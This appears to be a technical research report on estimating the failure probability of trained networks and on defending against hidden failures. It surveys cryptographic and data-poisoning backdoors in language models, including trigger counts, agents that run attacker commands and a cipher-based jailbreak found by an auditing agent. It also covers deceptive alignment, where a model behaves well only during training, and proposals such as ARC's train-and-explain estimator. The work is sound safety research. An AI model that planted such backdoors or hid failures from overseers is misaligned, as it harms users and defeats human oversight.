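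Different parity functions are uncorrelated, since any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. For any fixed function with values between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The averaged gradient depends on the secret subset only through correlations like these, so a tiny amount of noise hides which subset it is. Gradients computed on single examples don't have this problem, which is why gradient descent on Abbe and Sandon's special network can learn parities.

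Small details of the initial weights can determine whether a network learns a function. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer trained on the parity of all d input bits, each written as +1 or −1. Gradient descent learns this function perfectly when the hidden-layer weights start as random +1s and −1s, but when they start as Gaussian, noisy gradient descent on one standard loss does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

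Initial weights of +1 and −1 help because a hidden unit with such weights w computes the sum w·x, and (d − w·x)/2 is the number of positions where w and x differ. Whether that number is odd or even gives the parity of x, up to a sign that depends only on w, so each hidden unit's sum determines the parity before training begins. Gradient descent still succeeds if Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about 1/d is added to these weights, but the proof does not extend to much larger noise.

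Cryptographic functions are even harder to learn. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. By definition, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict these outputs from examples, so gradient descent can't either, even on a specially built network.

These limits make it unlikely that training would accidentally hide a failure behind cryptography. Suppose the training data contained the failing input x* from the preimage example, together with the bad output. A network could fit that example by memorising x*. It could also compute g(x) and compare the result with y = g(x*), but this takes much more circuitry, and half of that circuitry would not fit the data any better, so gradient descent would have no small improvements to follow.

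Still, these limits don't rule out accidental obfuscation. They concern which functions a network can learn, but the difficulty of estimating failures also depends on how the network computes those functions. A network could compute an easily learned function in a way that nobody can efficiently analyse. The proofs also assume that the network learns from inputs and labels, whereas a language model's training text can include a description of an algorithm. For networks with random initial weights, Abbe and Sandon conjecture, but do not prove, that training fails whenever the target function has negligible average squared correlation with the untrained network.

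### Failures that arrive with the data

Backdoors that don't use cryptography can also cause harm, and someone with no access to the developer's computers can plant one by writing some of the training data. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text it takes to teach a language model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on twice that amount. They used three seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

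Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack did not succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

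The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when the dataset was so small that 750 would have been almost half of it. Success became common at about 1,000.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this for agents that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, then put each model through three further stages of training on clean data. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was ordinary-looking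 text, the success rate was 13% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion. When it was a rare string of symbols, the rates were 2%, 4% and 10.5%.

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples and did about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability. The attack still worked on the largest model when only one token in 200,000 was poisoned. That is about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

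Larger models sometimes retain less of the effect of poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how far planted online discussions shifted a model's preference between two named entities. After instruction tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. This may be because a preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which clean training can correct, while a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

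Data poisoning doesn't tamper with T or s. The attacker publishes text, the developer collects it into z, and the developer then draws a seed and runs T exactly as stated. A replay of the run would match bit for bit, and a proof of training would be valid. A tampered seed can produce a network that honest seeds almost never produce, but poisoned data can plant a backdoor under most honest seeds. The resulting backdoored networks can't all fall within the small share η on which the estimator may fail, so an estimator that meets the honest-seed guarantee for the poisoned dataset has to handle the backdoor correctly.

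Whether the backdoor raises the failure probability p(θ) depends on the input distribution D. If the trigger is a rare string, it almost never appears by chance, so p(θ) can be close to zero for ordinary inputs. Hu and colleagues' ordinary-looking trigger was a kind of file path that one organisation's computers might contain. p(θ) could be high for that organisation and negligible for everyone else, and an average over all users would hide the difference.

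Poisoned data also cannot easily plant the kind of trigger that cryptography protects. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a secret rule V that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker can influence training only through examples labelled according to V, and these must come from the same distribution on which the attack's success is measured. If training works, the trained model misbehaves on most triggers and few other inputs, so we can use it to recognise triggers. Anyone with as many labelled examples could therefore learn V efficiently by running the same training. So if no efficient algorithm can learn V, poisoned labels cannot install it. This holds for any efficient training algorithm that does not itself depend on V, including gradient descent on Abbe and Sandon's special network.

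Kaneko tested two kinds of secret key on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recovering the key required solving a hard problem related to lattices.

The theorem doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the seed, edit the weights, optimise the training inputs against the secret rule or spell the rule out in the text. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko notes that reconstructing a rule from examples is different from detecting a backdoor without them. An estimator that sees only the weights has no such examples, while one that also sees z may have them, mixed in with billions of clean tokens. But even z may not contain examples of the trigger. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz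 and others in which a model learned responses to prompts that never appeared in its training data. Choudhary and colleagues note that no existing poisoning attack has been proved undetectable, and that some leave visible traces in a network's internal activations.

### Deceptive alignment, with training as the adversary

Failures can also arise without an attacker, as with the deceptively aligned systems mentioned earlier, which behave well only during training. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor. The system we wanted corresponds to the clean model, the deceptive system to the backdoored model, and any clue that training is over to the trigger. Ordinary training produces the deceptive system, so in the analogy the training process is the adversary.

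Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work, describes the adversary as a worst-case assumption about training, although training is not designed to defeat an estimator. A defence that works against every possible adversary also works against whatever training does. According to ARC, however, an unrestricted adversary always wins, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

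In ARC's version, which is a game, the attacker first chooses a clean function. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a second function that behaves differently on the trigger but almost identically elsewhere. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must tell which pair it received. A defender with unlimited computing power can win if the two functions differ rarely enough, for example by training new models on the given function's outputs and checking whether they agree with it on the input. ARC doubts that this would work against deceptive alignment, because the trigger there is not random and a newly trained model might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

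Under cryptographic assumptions, a defender limited to polynomial time can lose. The attacker starts from a pseudorandom function and "punctures" it by making a key that works on every input except one. The attacker then changes the output on that input and obfuscates the program so that no efficient test can find the change.

ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything this precise, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, meaning that its behaviour has an exception somewhere and nobody can follow its workings. Despite years of effort, researchers still understand little of how most trained networks work. This is a reason for caution, but efficient estimation may still be possible, because a network that people can't understand can still have statistical regularities that an algorithm could use.

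Training might also be more likely to produce a network with a hidden exception than one without it. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains that networks with the same performance on the training data can compute their answers in different ways and behave differently on new inputs. The paper uses a result from Bayesian statistics in which each candidate solution has an approximate score of nℓ + λ ln n, where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the average loss and λ measures the solution's complexity. Solutions with lower scores are more probable.

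Suppose a simple but misaligned solution has a loss 0.001 higher than the intended one and a λ 10 lower. The score favours the misaligned solution until n reaches about 117,000. If its failures are too rare to affect the loss at all, the score favours it for every n, and more strongly as n grows. The formula describes Bayesian inference, which gradient descent may not follow closely. It also does not measure how hard the failure would be to find, and a simple solution might be easier to analyse than a complex one.

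### From a proof that no longer applies to an estimator that works

The preimage proof turns an accurate estimator into an attack on g. The attack no longer works if the guarantee covers only networks that T produces and T never produces networks like those in the proof. In that case, we can't conclude from the proof whether an accurate estimator exists.

Almost all large random formulas with five clauses per variable, like those in the earlier example with 200 variables, have no satisfying setting. Yet nobody knows an efficient way to prove this for a typical one, and the NP-hardness proof doesn't apply to typical random formulas. Estimating failure probabilities for trained networks could be hard in the same way, for reasons unrelated to signatures or planted strings.

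A proof that an estimator exists would have to specify a realistic T, including its architecture and distribution of initial weights, and a class of datasets. It would then have to give an efficient algorithm and show that it is accurate for most seeds. The existing theorem of this kind, by Wu and colleagues, covers untrained networks with random weights. An impossibility proof would have to show that realistically trained networks encode some problem that is hard on average. The universality theorems show this only for specially built networks, and the parity results concern what networks can learn, so neither settles the question for ordinary training.

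According to ARC, a developer guarding against deceptive alignment has one advantage over the defender in ARC's cryptographic game, because the developer can observe the entire training process. The attacker in the game relies on a secret key that would let the defender easily spot the backdoor, whereas in deceptive alignment nobody is keeping a key from the developer. Hilton suggests examining the data and watching the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

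## Giving the estimator a record of the training run

The cryptographic constructions described so far all hide a failure behind a secret, such as a signing key or a sparse direction. ARC argues that this gives an advantage to anyone who can watch the network being made. The argument has three steps:

1. With the secret, recognising the failure is easy.
2. Whoever made the weights had to use the secret to do it.
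3. Someone who sees the whole computation therefore sees the secret.

The formal definition of a backdoor supports the second step. Goldwasser et al. define Backdoor as a training procedure that outputs a key along with the network, so a complete record of running Backdoor contains the key. The impossibility proofs do not cover an estimator with such a record. For example, Kalavasis et al. and Choudhary et al. consider tests that receive only the finished network.

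Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center argues that watching training is necessary, because no method that reads only the finished weights could handle an obfuscated network in the worst case. Even if he is right, watching training may not be enough.

### A game in which the defender sees the attacker's work

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) sets out the formal version of ARC's backdoor game, in which the attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance. The attacker's second function f\* must differ from the clean function f on the random trigger x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D. The attacker learns x\* only after choosing f. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an f that already had a backdoor at x\* and produce f\* by removing it.

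In 2024, ARC suggested several changes to this game, including giving the defender the attacker's computational trace "as an analogy for observing the training process". ARC did not analyse this version, and no one seems to have published an analysis of it since.

Taken literally, it is too easy for the defender. The attacker needs x\* to write f\*, so x\* is in the trace, and the defender only has to check whether its own input appears there. D gives x\* probability at most ε, so an ordinary input would match by accident at most that often.

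A model can respond to a signal using only a condition that recognises it, and real training doesn't start with someone supplying the trigger. A more realistic game would therefore combine the trace with another of ARC's suggestions, which is to let the attacker choose any trigger that satisfies a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The trace would then contain the condition, but perhaps no input that meets it.

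The closest later work is Kaneko's classification of backdoors by the route the secret takes to the network. This report adds the last column of this table, which follows from whether the secret enters before or after the record begins.

| Backdoor | How the secret reaches the network | Whether a record contains the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The supplier modifies the model | Yes, if the record covers the modification |
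| Random Fourier features | Through the random bits of training | No, if the record begins with the finished seed |
| Cryptographic circuit in a transformer | The attacker writes the weights | Yes, if the record covers the writing |
| Punctured function in ARC's game | The attacker chooses the function | Yes, if the record covers the choice |
| Poisoned labels | Through the dataset | Only as labelled examples |

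### The preimage example with a full record

In the version of the preimage example where T flips a fair coin, T plants a failing input x\* on heads and stores a random y on tails. An efficient estimator that is given only T and the weights can be right about at most roughly half of these networks.

Suppose the estimator now has a record of every value that T computed, and assume again that g never maps two inputs to the same output. The estimator looks up the coin flip. If it was heads, the estimator reads x\* from the record, runs the network once to confirm that it fails on x\*, and outputs 2⁻ᵏ. If it was tails, the estimator outputs zero. It is wrong only if a random y happens to be an output of g, which has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, or less than one in a billion for k = 30.

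The transcript τ would not be enough here, because T discarded x\* before it produced the first weight setting. The estimator needs either the seed or T's intermediate values.

An estimator that doesn't know where T stores x\* can run the network on every k-bit value in the record. This is slow but still efficient in the cryptographic sense. It works whenever T computes g in the ordinary way, because x\* then appears in the record as the input to g.

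### The signature backdoor with a full record

In the signature backdoor, the bank's supplier adds a circuit that checks whether an n-bit block σ is a valid signature on the rest of the application. If it is, a single bit b determines the outcome. A complete record of the supplier's work contains both keys and the step that adds the circuit.

The record also settles whether the public key is genuine, which no efficient test can determine from a Lamport key alone.

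The estimator can then calculate how often ordinary applications set off the override. Suppose signatures have 256 bits, each message has exactly one valid signature, and σ is uniformly random in ordinary applications. The chance of a valid signature is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸. Count it as a failure if the network approves a loan that the clean classifier would refuse. If the clean classifier refuses 30% of applications and b is an independent fair coin, then

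p(θ) = 0.3 × 0.5 × 2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

If ordinary applications leave the block blank, it is valid with only negligible probability, because nobody can forge signatures. This gives an upper bound, but not an estimate with small relative error.

The private key is more useful when somebody chooses the inputs. The bank can use it to sign altered applications like those of the supplier's customers, confirm that the network approves all of them, and include them in D. If one applicant in 10,000 bought the service and would otherwise have been refused, the failure probability would be 10⁻⁴. The bank still needs another source to learn how many applicants buy the service, because that depends on the supplier's business.

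### The same information at different costs

If T is deterministic once s and z are fixed, then T, s and z determine every value in the computation. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without a training set. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, in principle determines everything about the network.

The equivalence also holds in the other direction if the record is complete, because a full computational trace begins with the seed and the data and so contains s and z. The only difference is whether the estimator reads the intermediate values or recomputes them in one more training run.

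A model with 10 billion weights might be trained for 100,000 steps on 2 million tokens per step. Common training methods keep two running averages for each weight, so saving the full state at 4 bytes per number takes about 120 gigabytes.

| What somebody stores | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The code, the seed and 200 billion tokens of data | 0.8 terabytes |
| The full state at every 1,000th step | 12 terabytes |
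| The weights alone at every step, at 2 bytes each | 2 petabytes |
| The full state at every step | 12 petabytes |
| The result of every arithmetic operation, at 2 bytes each | 24 zettabytes |

The last row uses the standard approximation of six operations per weight per token, which gives 1.2 × 10²² operations. A processor that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about a year to repeat the run, and 1,000 such processors would need about eight hours, so repeating the run is far more practical than storing 24 zettabytes.

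Saving every 1,000th state is a reasonable compromise. To examine a particular step, one can start from the nearest earlier saved state and replay at most 1% of the run. Without software for exact replay, however, a rerun cannot recover some of the information in the original record.

An estimator that reads the whole training record takes at least as long as training did, so the practical plan is to process the record as training produces it and keep only a short explanation.

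### A secret from before the record

The secret-key argument assumes that the record goes back far enough to include x\*. Suppose the author of a document in z chooses x\* but publishes only y = g(x\*), which T copies into the weights. The record then contains y from the beginning but never x\*.

Trigger-finding and estimation both fail in this case because a complete record of T gives the estimator nothing it couldn't already read from the weights. The same is true of the random-features backdoor, because the supplier chooses the secret direction before T starts.

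The obvious remedy is to start the record earlier, so that it covers how the data was made. A developer could do this for data that its own programs generated, but not for text that millions of people wrote on their own computers.

If the secret enters only through labels, a defender with enough labelled triggers can relearn the rule, as Kaneko's theorem shows. Kaneko also measured how many more examples a defender needs without those labels. In this experiment, an input triggered the backdoor if it contained all k chosen strings. With correct labels, a defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to get the error down to 5%, for every k from 1 to 10. A second defender had only the backdoored model and used a search method called Piccolo to propose likely triggers. It did as well as the first with one or two strings, but needed roughly three times as many examples with three to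 eight. With ten strings, most of its runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

A copy of the rule that is accurate to within a few percent is still too inaccurate for estimating how often a rare failure occurs. Suppose one ordinary input in a billion is a trigger, and the defender's copy wrongly flags 1% of the others. Counting flagged inputs would then give an estimate ten million times too high. The copy is useful for recognising likely triggers, but estimating the failure rate requires the exact rule, or a copy with an error rate well below one in a billion.

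### A trigger that nobody knows

In Paul Christiano's best-known example of a hidden failure, a model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and then behaves badly. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The model can check for the factors by multiplying, so it doesn't need to store them or any other secret key.

A comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes Christiano's point that an adversary can perfectly understand a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of a certain number, and still be unable to find an input on which it misbehaves. A record of training may show how the model learned this rule, but training never computed the factors, so finding a trigger still requires factoring the number.

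Estimation can succeed, provided somebody has specified D. Suppose each input contains one uniformly random 1,024-bit string, and the model misbehaves if that string is one of the two 1,024-bit primes. The estimator can calculate the failure probability, 2/2¹⁰²⁴ or about 10⁻³⁰⁸, without knowing either prime.

The real input distribution will change on the day somebody publishes the factors, and no analysis of the network can predict when that will be, because it depends on mathematics and computing. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes this as the second record in 16 days. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's records to faster engineering and extrapolates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder.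 *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) found no public evidence as of December 5 that anyone had broken RSA-2048.

An estimator could provide the conditional probability that the model misbehaves if the input contains the factors, which is 1. That is far more alarming than 10⁻³⁰⁸, and it doesn't depend on a forecast. To calculate it, the estimator has to reason about an input that nobody can yet write down.

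One commenter on the same essay proposes letting the adversary make small changes to the model's internals, so that the model acts as if it had seen the factors. Another replies that the model could implement the rule in an obfuscated form, and then the necessary change might be arbitrarily large. A record of training could help if the rule was easy to read when it first formed and became obfuscated later.

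The discussion also considers a model that misbehaves when given text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. People strongly expect that such text exists, but nobody has proved it. Treating the hash as random gives a failure probability of 2⁻⁵¹² for random inputs of any fixed length. For inputs of exactly 512 bits, the same assumption gives about a 37% chance that no input triggers the failure. The estimate of 2⁻⁵¹² is then a sensible average over the possibilities, as in the preimage example without the seed, but it may be wrong for SHA-512 itself.

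### A secret that the record contains but nobody can extract

A complete record can also be useless to an efficient algorithm. In the simplest case, T copies a logical formula from the data into the weights, and finding a trigger and estimating the failure probability both remain NP-hard even with the record.

A result from cryptography challenges the third step of the secret-key argument more directly. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2016), in *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions*, study programs that output a value y = f(x) for some one-way function f. They ask whether someone with the program's code, its inputs and its random bits can always recover a suitable x. An estimator with T, s and z is in the same position. Applied to training, their construction works as follows:

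1. There is a family of one-way functions fₑ, one for each value of a public index e. The seed determines e, so nobody knows it when the data is written.
2. The dataset contains an obfuscated program with a hidden key. Given e, the program uses the key to compute a pseudorandom string x\*, then outputs y = fₑ(x\*).
3. T runs the program and stores e and y in the weights. The network fails on x exactly when fₑ(x) = y.

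The failing input depends on e, so it did not exist before training. The record contains every operation of the program that T ran to compute y. Even so, if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient algorithm can recover a failing input from that record.

Suppose some efficient extractor could find x\*. We can replace the program with one that has the value y written into it for this particular e, and whose key works everywhere except at e. The two programs behave identically, so after obfuscation no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, and the extractor must still succeed. But the new program never computes x\*, and its key reveals nothing useful about x\*. The extractor would therefore have to invert fₑ on what is effectively a random input, which contradicts the assumption that fₑ is one-way.

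Trigger-finding therefore fails. Whether estimation succeeds depends on what else the estimator knows. If fₑ never maps two inputs to the same output and someone truthfully tells the estimator that the program always outputs a value of fₑ, the answer is 2⁻ᵏ for k-bit inputs. Without that information, estimation can fail too. If each fₑ is a pseudorandom generator, one more swap replaces y with a truly random string, which almost certainly has no matching input. The estimator cannot detect this swap either. The swap requires someone to write the data after learning e, so it rules out a guarantee for every seed and every dataset, but not one that covers only data written before the seed is honestly chosen.

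Bitansky and colleagues also prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, there are one-way functions for which extraction always works if the outside input has a bounded length. This doesn't help an estimator much, because whoever plants a failure chooses the function and can avoid the extractable ones.

The construction shows that a full record is not enough in the worst case, although ordinary training doesn't run programs that it finds in its data. To show that a record is enough for a realistic T, someone would have to argue that training forms its rules in steps simple enough to follow.

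### What auditors gain from the training data

Experiments on language models give some idea of how useful the training data, one part of the record, is in practice. In 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams with different access tried to identify the hidden objective of a model the researchers had deliberately misaligned. A game like this can show whether the data helps people find a problem they know is there, but not how often they would raise a false alarm about a clean model.

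In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) changed the task so that the auditor did not know whether anything was wrong. The auditor, an AI agent (Claude Sonnet 4), examined eight models fine-tuned on malicious datasets and five fine-tuned on benign ones. The examples in the malicious datasets looked harmless enough to pass content filters. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

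| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after the additional training | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a harm test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The data was most useful for working out how to provoke the failure. In one attack, the model answered harmful requests only if written in a cipher. The auditor learned the cipher from three training examples, encoded a request for bomb-making instructions, and decoded the harmful reply. In another case, the auditor read the backdoor's trigger string directly from the data.

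These percentages are imprecise because there were only 100 audits of benign models for each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. Some of the high scores for benign models were partly justified, because harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards. The auditor scored how dangerous each model seemed, but Egler and colleagues did not ask it to estimate how often the model would fail on ordinary inputs. The auditor also had neither the seed nor any checkpoints from within the run, so the experiment tests access to z rather than to a full transcript.

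Of all the attacks, the auditor detected subliminal learning least often. In this attack, a model learns misaligned behaviour from number sequences that a misaligned model generated. The auditor had every number that caused the change, but nothing in the numbers looked suspicious. When it did detect the attack, it was often because it had mistaken the wording of the prompts for a jailbreak and tried that wording on harmful requests.

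## Building an explanation of the network while it trains

The auditing agents in that experiment saw the training data only after training had finished, and had to guess which parts mattered. ARC wants to run a second algorithm during training to record the network's structure as it forms, producing the explanation, π. Only an estimator has to use π, so it can be as incomprehensible to people as the weights are.

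The Alignment Research Center (ARC) measures such an estimator against sampling, which runs the network on random inputs. In November 2025, ARC set out its *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that an estimator that reasons from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computing time. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presents the principle as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

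### Estimating without trusting samples

ARC has no formal definition of a mechanistic estimator. Its working rule is that the estimator must never extrapolate from observed behaviour to unobserved behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 on n-bit inputs, and a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because it can revise its estimate only for the 100 inputs it has checked. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists. The estimator may return 1 once it has that explanation.

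Michael Winer's account of the Alignment Research Center's research uses the example of estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If we check 10,000 of them at random and find that 5,100 do, sampling gives an estimate of 51%. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that each number has a 50% chance, independently of the others. Each check then determines the answer for only one number out of about a billion and leaves the rest at 50%, so the estimate is 50.00001%. The estimator may pick the numbers at random, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them. Its estimate could be poor if the independence assumption is wrong. In that case, ARC expects some argument to explain the dependence, and that argument could go into π.

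The rule is strict because a deceptive system would behave well on the inputs that a tester is likely to sample.

Knowing the structure can also greatly reduce computation. Suppose the catastrophe detector fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one failure. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million runs by ARC's count, but each condition would then occur only about once. Getting the error on each estimate down to 10% would take more like 300 million runs, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

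### Why reasoning might keep up with sampling

Suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits, and a rough analysis puts its average output at 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that some structure in the circuit must explain a difference this large, and describes two kinds.

Parts of the circuit may share inputs. For example, both brackets in (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) contain x₂. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a probability of 1/16 for the whole expression. The correct probability is 1/8, because the expression needs only three bits to be true. In such cases, π can identify the shared input.

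Alternatively, only the first 10 bits may affect the output, and the circuit may happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible values. There is no reason for the 49%, so π contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator then runs the circuit on all 1,024 values and gets the exact answer.

If the estimator has time to check only 512 of the cases, it treats each of the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error is then about 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random samples. This modest improvement shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. Once π has described the structure, the remaining detail is effectively random, and the estimator has to work through it case by case.

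### The statement with a training algorithm in it

The basic principle promises that a good π exists for every network, which is little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". It splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x, both random. For the engineering assistant, c might describe the customer and x the project. Let p(θ, c) be the chance that the network fails in context c, averaged over x. The conjecture is then:

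1. For every network architecture, there is a mechanistic estimator G.
2. For every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant factor longer than T. Both receive the same seed s. T outputs the weights θ = T(s), and E outputs the explanation π = E(s).
3. For every tolerance ε above zero, G takes θ, π, c and ε, runs for about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and satisfies

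mean of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − p(θ, c))² ≤ ε² × mean of p(θ, c)(1 − p(θ, c)),

where both means are over random s and c.

The right-hand side is the mean squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs. With ε = 0.001, for example, G has to be as accurate as a million samples in roughly the time it would take to run them. Always answering zero also meets this bound if failures are rare enough. ARC's version covers any numerical output, with the output's variance in place of p(1 − p). ARC writes T(s) instead of T(s, z) because it counts the random choice of training data as part of the seed.

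G comes before T, so it can't include facts about a particular training run, and anything specific to the run has to reach G through π. E comes after T and may be tailored to it, although the conjecture doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the right E.

A bound on the mean squared error over seeds also gives an honest-seed guarantee. If the mean is B, the squared error exceeds 100B for at most 1% of seeds.

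If E takes as long as T, the developer pays for training twice. ARC considers that a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

### Why π is short and the context is random

Without a context, the conjecture would be trivial, because for any network π could contain the failure probability and G could output it. To prevent this, ARC draws c at random and requires G to produce an answer for that c. E has to produce π without access to c, so π needs to contain information that helps with most contexts.

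A long enough π could still list the answer for every context. In the basic version, ARC therefore limits the length of π to a constant times the length of θ. This works only if there are too many contexts to list. For a network with a billion weights, π would have room for the answers to 1,024 contexts, but not for the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ contexts that 64 bits allow.

ARC gives two other reasons for the limit. It wants to learn π in parallel with the weights θ, so updating π should take about as long as updating θ. It also thinks that any object's structure has a compact description, and that an object with far more structure than its own size would be an "outrageous coincidence".

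G does not have to be accurate for every context c. A context could be a program that the network then runs, so accuracy for every c would require G to analyse arbitrary programs without any advice about them. This weaker requirement allows G to be badly wrong in a context that comes up once in a million draws.

Removing the time limits on T and E recovers the worst-case version. An unlimited T can search all possible weights for the ones that are hardest for G, and an unlimited E can search all possible strings for the most helpful π. T then returns the same weights whatever the seed, so averaging over seeds no longer makes the task easier. The claim becomes the basic principle that every θ has some short π that lets G match sampling's error. This is consistent with the NP-hardness of relative estimation, because G only has to match sampling's error and doesn't have to find π itself.

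### Recording structure before anyone can hide it

Suppose T learns a readable program and obfuscates it before writing it into the weights. Under the usual assumptions about obfuscation, no efficient method can recover the readable version from the weights. But E runs alongside T, so it can copy the readable version into π before T obfuscates it. In the preimage example, E would copy the failing input x* from the seed into π, and G could use x* as an estimator with the full record would.

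Winer's plan follows the same logic. As training adds structure to the network, E records each addition in π. G uses π and a description of the inputs to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and the developer trains the model to reduce that estimate. Winer says it is "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest. For economic reasons, the developer would probably still deploy the original network after using the second model to align it.

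E can save only what T computes in readable form, so observing T does not help E if the data already contains an obfuscated program, as in the construction by Bitansky and colleagues.

The May 2026 post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random initial weights, which needs no explanation because it has no learned structure. The inductive step is a rule for updating the explanation π after each gradient step. ARC has made much more progress on the base case than on the inductive step.

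### Explanations that the estimator cannot check

The conjecture does not require G to verify π. Eric Neyman, who wrote the Alignment Research Center's essay on the principle, thinks this is acceptable. Under the conjecture, the accuracy guarantee already applies to the π that E produces, so a developer who runs the right E has the guarantee even if G cannot check π.

Neyman's second reason is that some true explanations have no short proof. Suppose T tries many settings of the weights and keeps an unlucky one, whose average output is much higher than its structure would suggest. For example, suppose each setting gives what is in effect a new random function from 2³⁰ inputs to 0 or 1. The standard deviation of the average output is then about 0.000015. If T tries a million settings and keeps the one with the highest average, that average will be about five standard deviations above 1/2, or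 0.50007.

Nothing in the network's structure explains the extra 0.00007. E had access to the search, so it can record in π that T kept the highest of a million, and G can calculate 0.50007 from that. But G cannot check the claim without a lot of computation. Reducing the typical sampling error to 0.00007 would take about 45 million samples.

This means π should leave out randomness that arose by accident, such as the 49% in the circuit example, but include randomness that T selected for. ARC also considered requiring verifiable explanations, but concluded that G would then take about |θ| times as long to run, which is impractical for a network with a billion weights.

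Neyman's argument works for developers who run E themselves. A supplier who hands over both θ and π could use π to claim that an unlucky network is typical, and G would accept the claim. A customer would therefore need proof that the supplier ran E honestly, as well as proof that it ran T.

### How far anyone has carried this out

| Problem | How the weights arise | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
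| Random half-spaces | At random | ARC reports an algorithm that competes with sampling in theory and in tests |
| Wide random networks | At random | Proof for polynomial activations, and measurements for ReLU |
| Two layers, with the second trained | At random, then gradient descent | Partial sketch |
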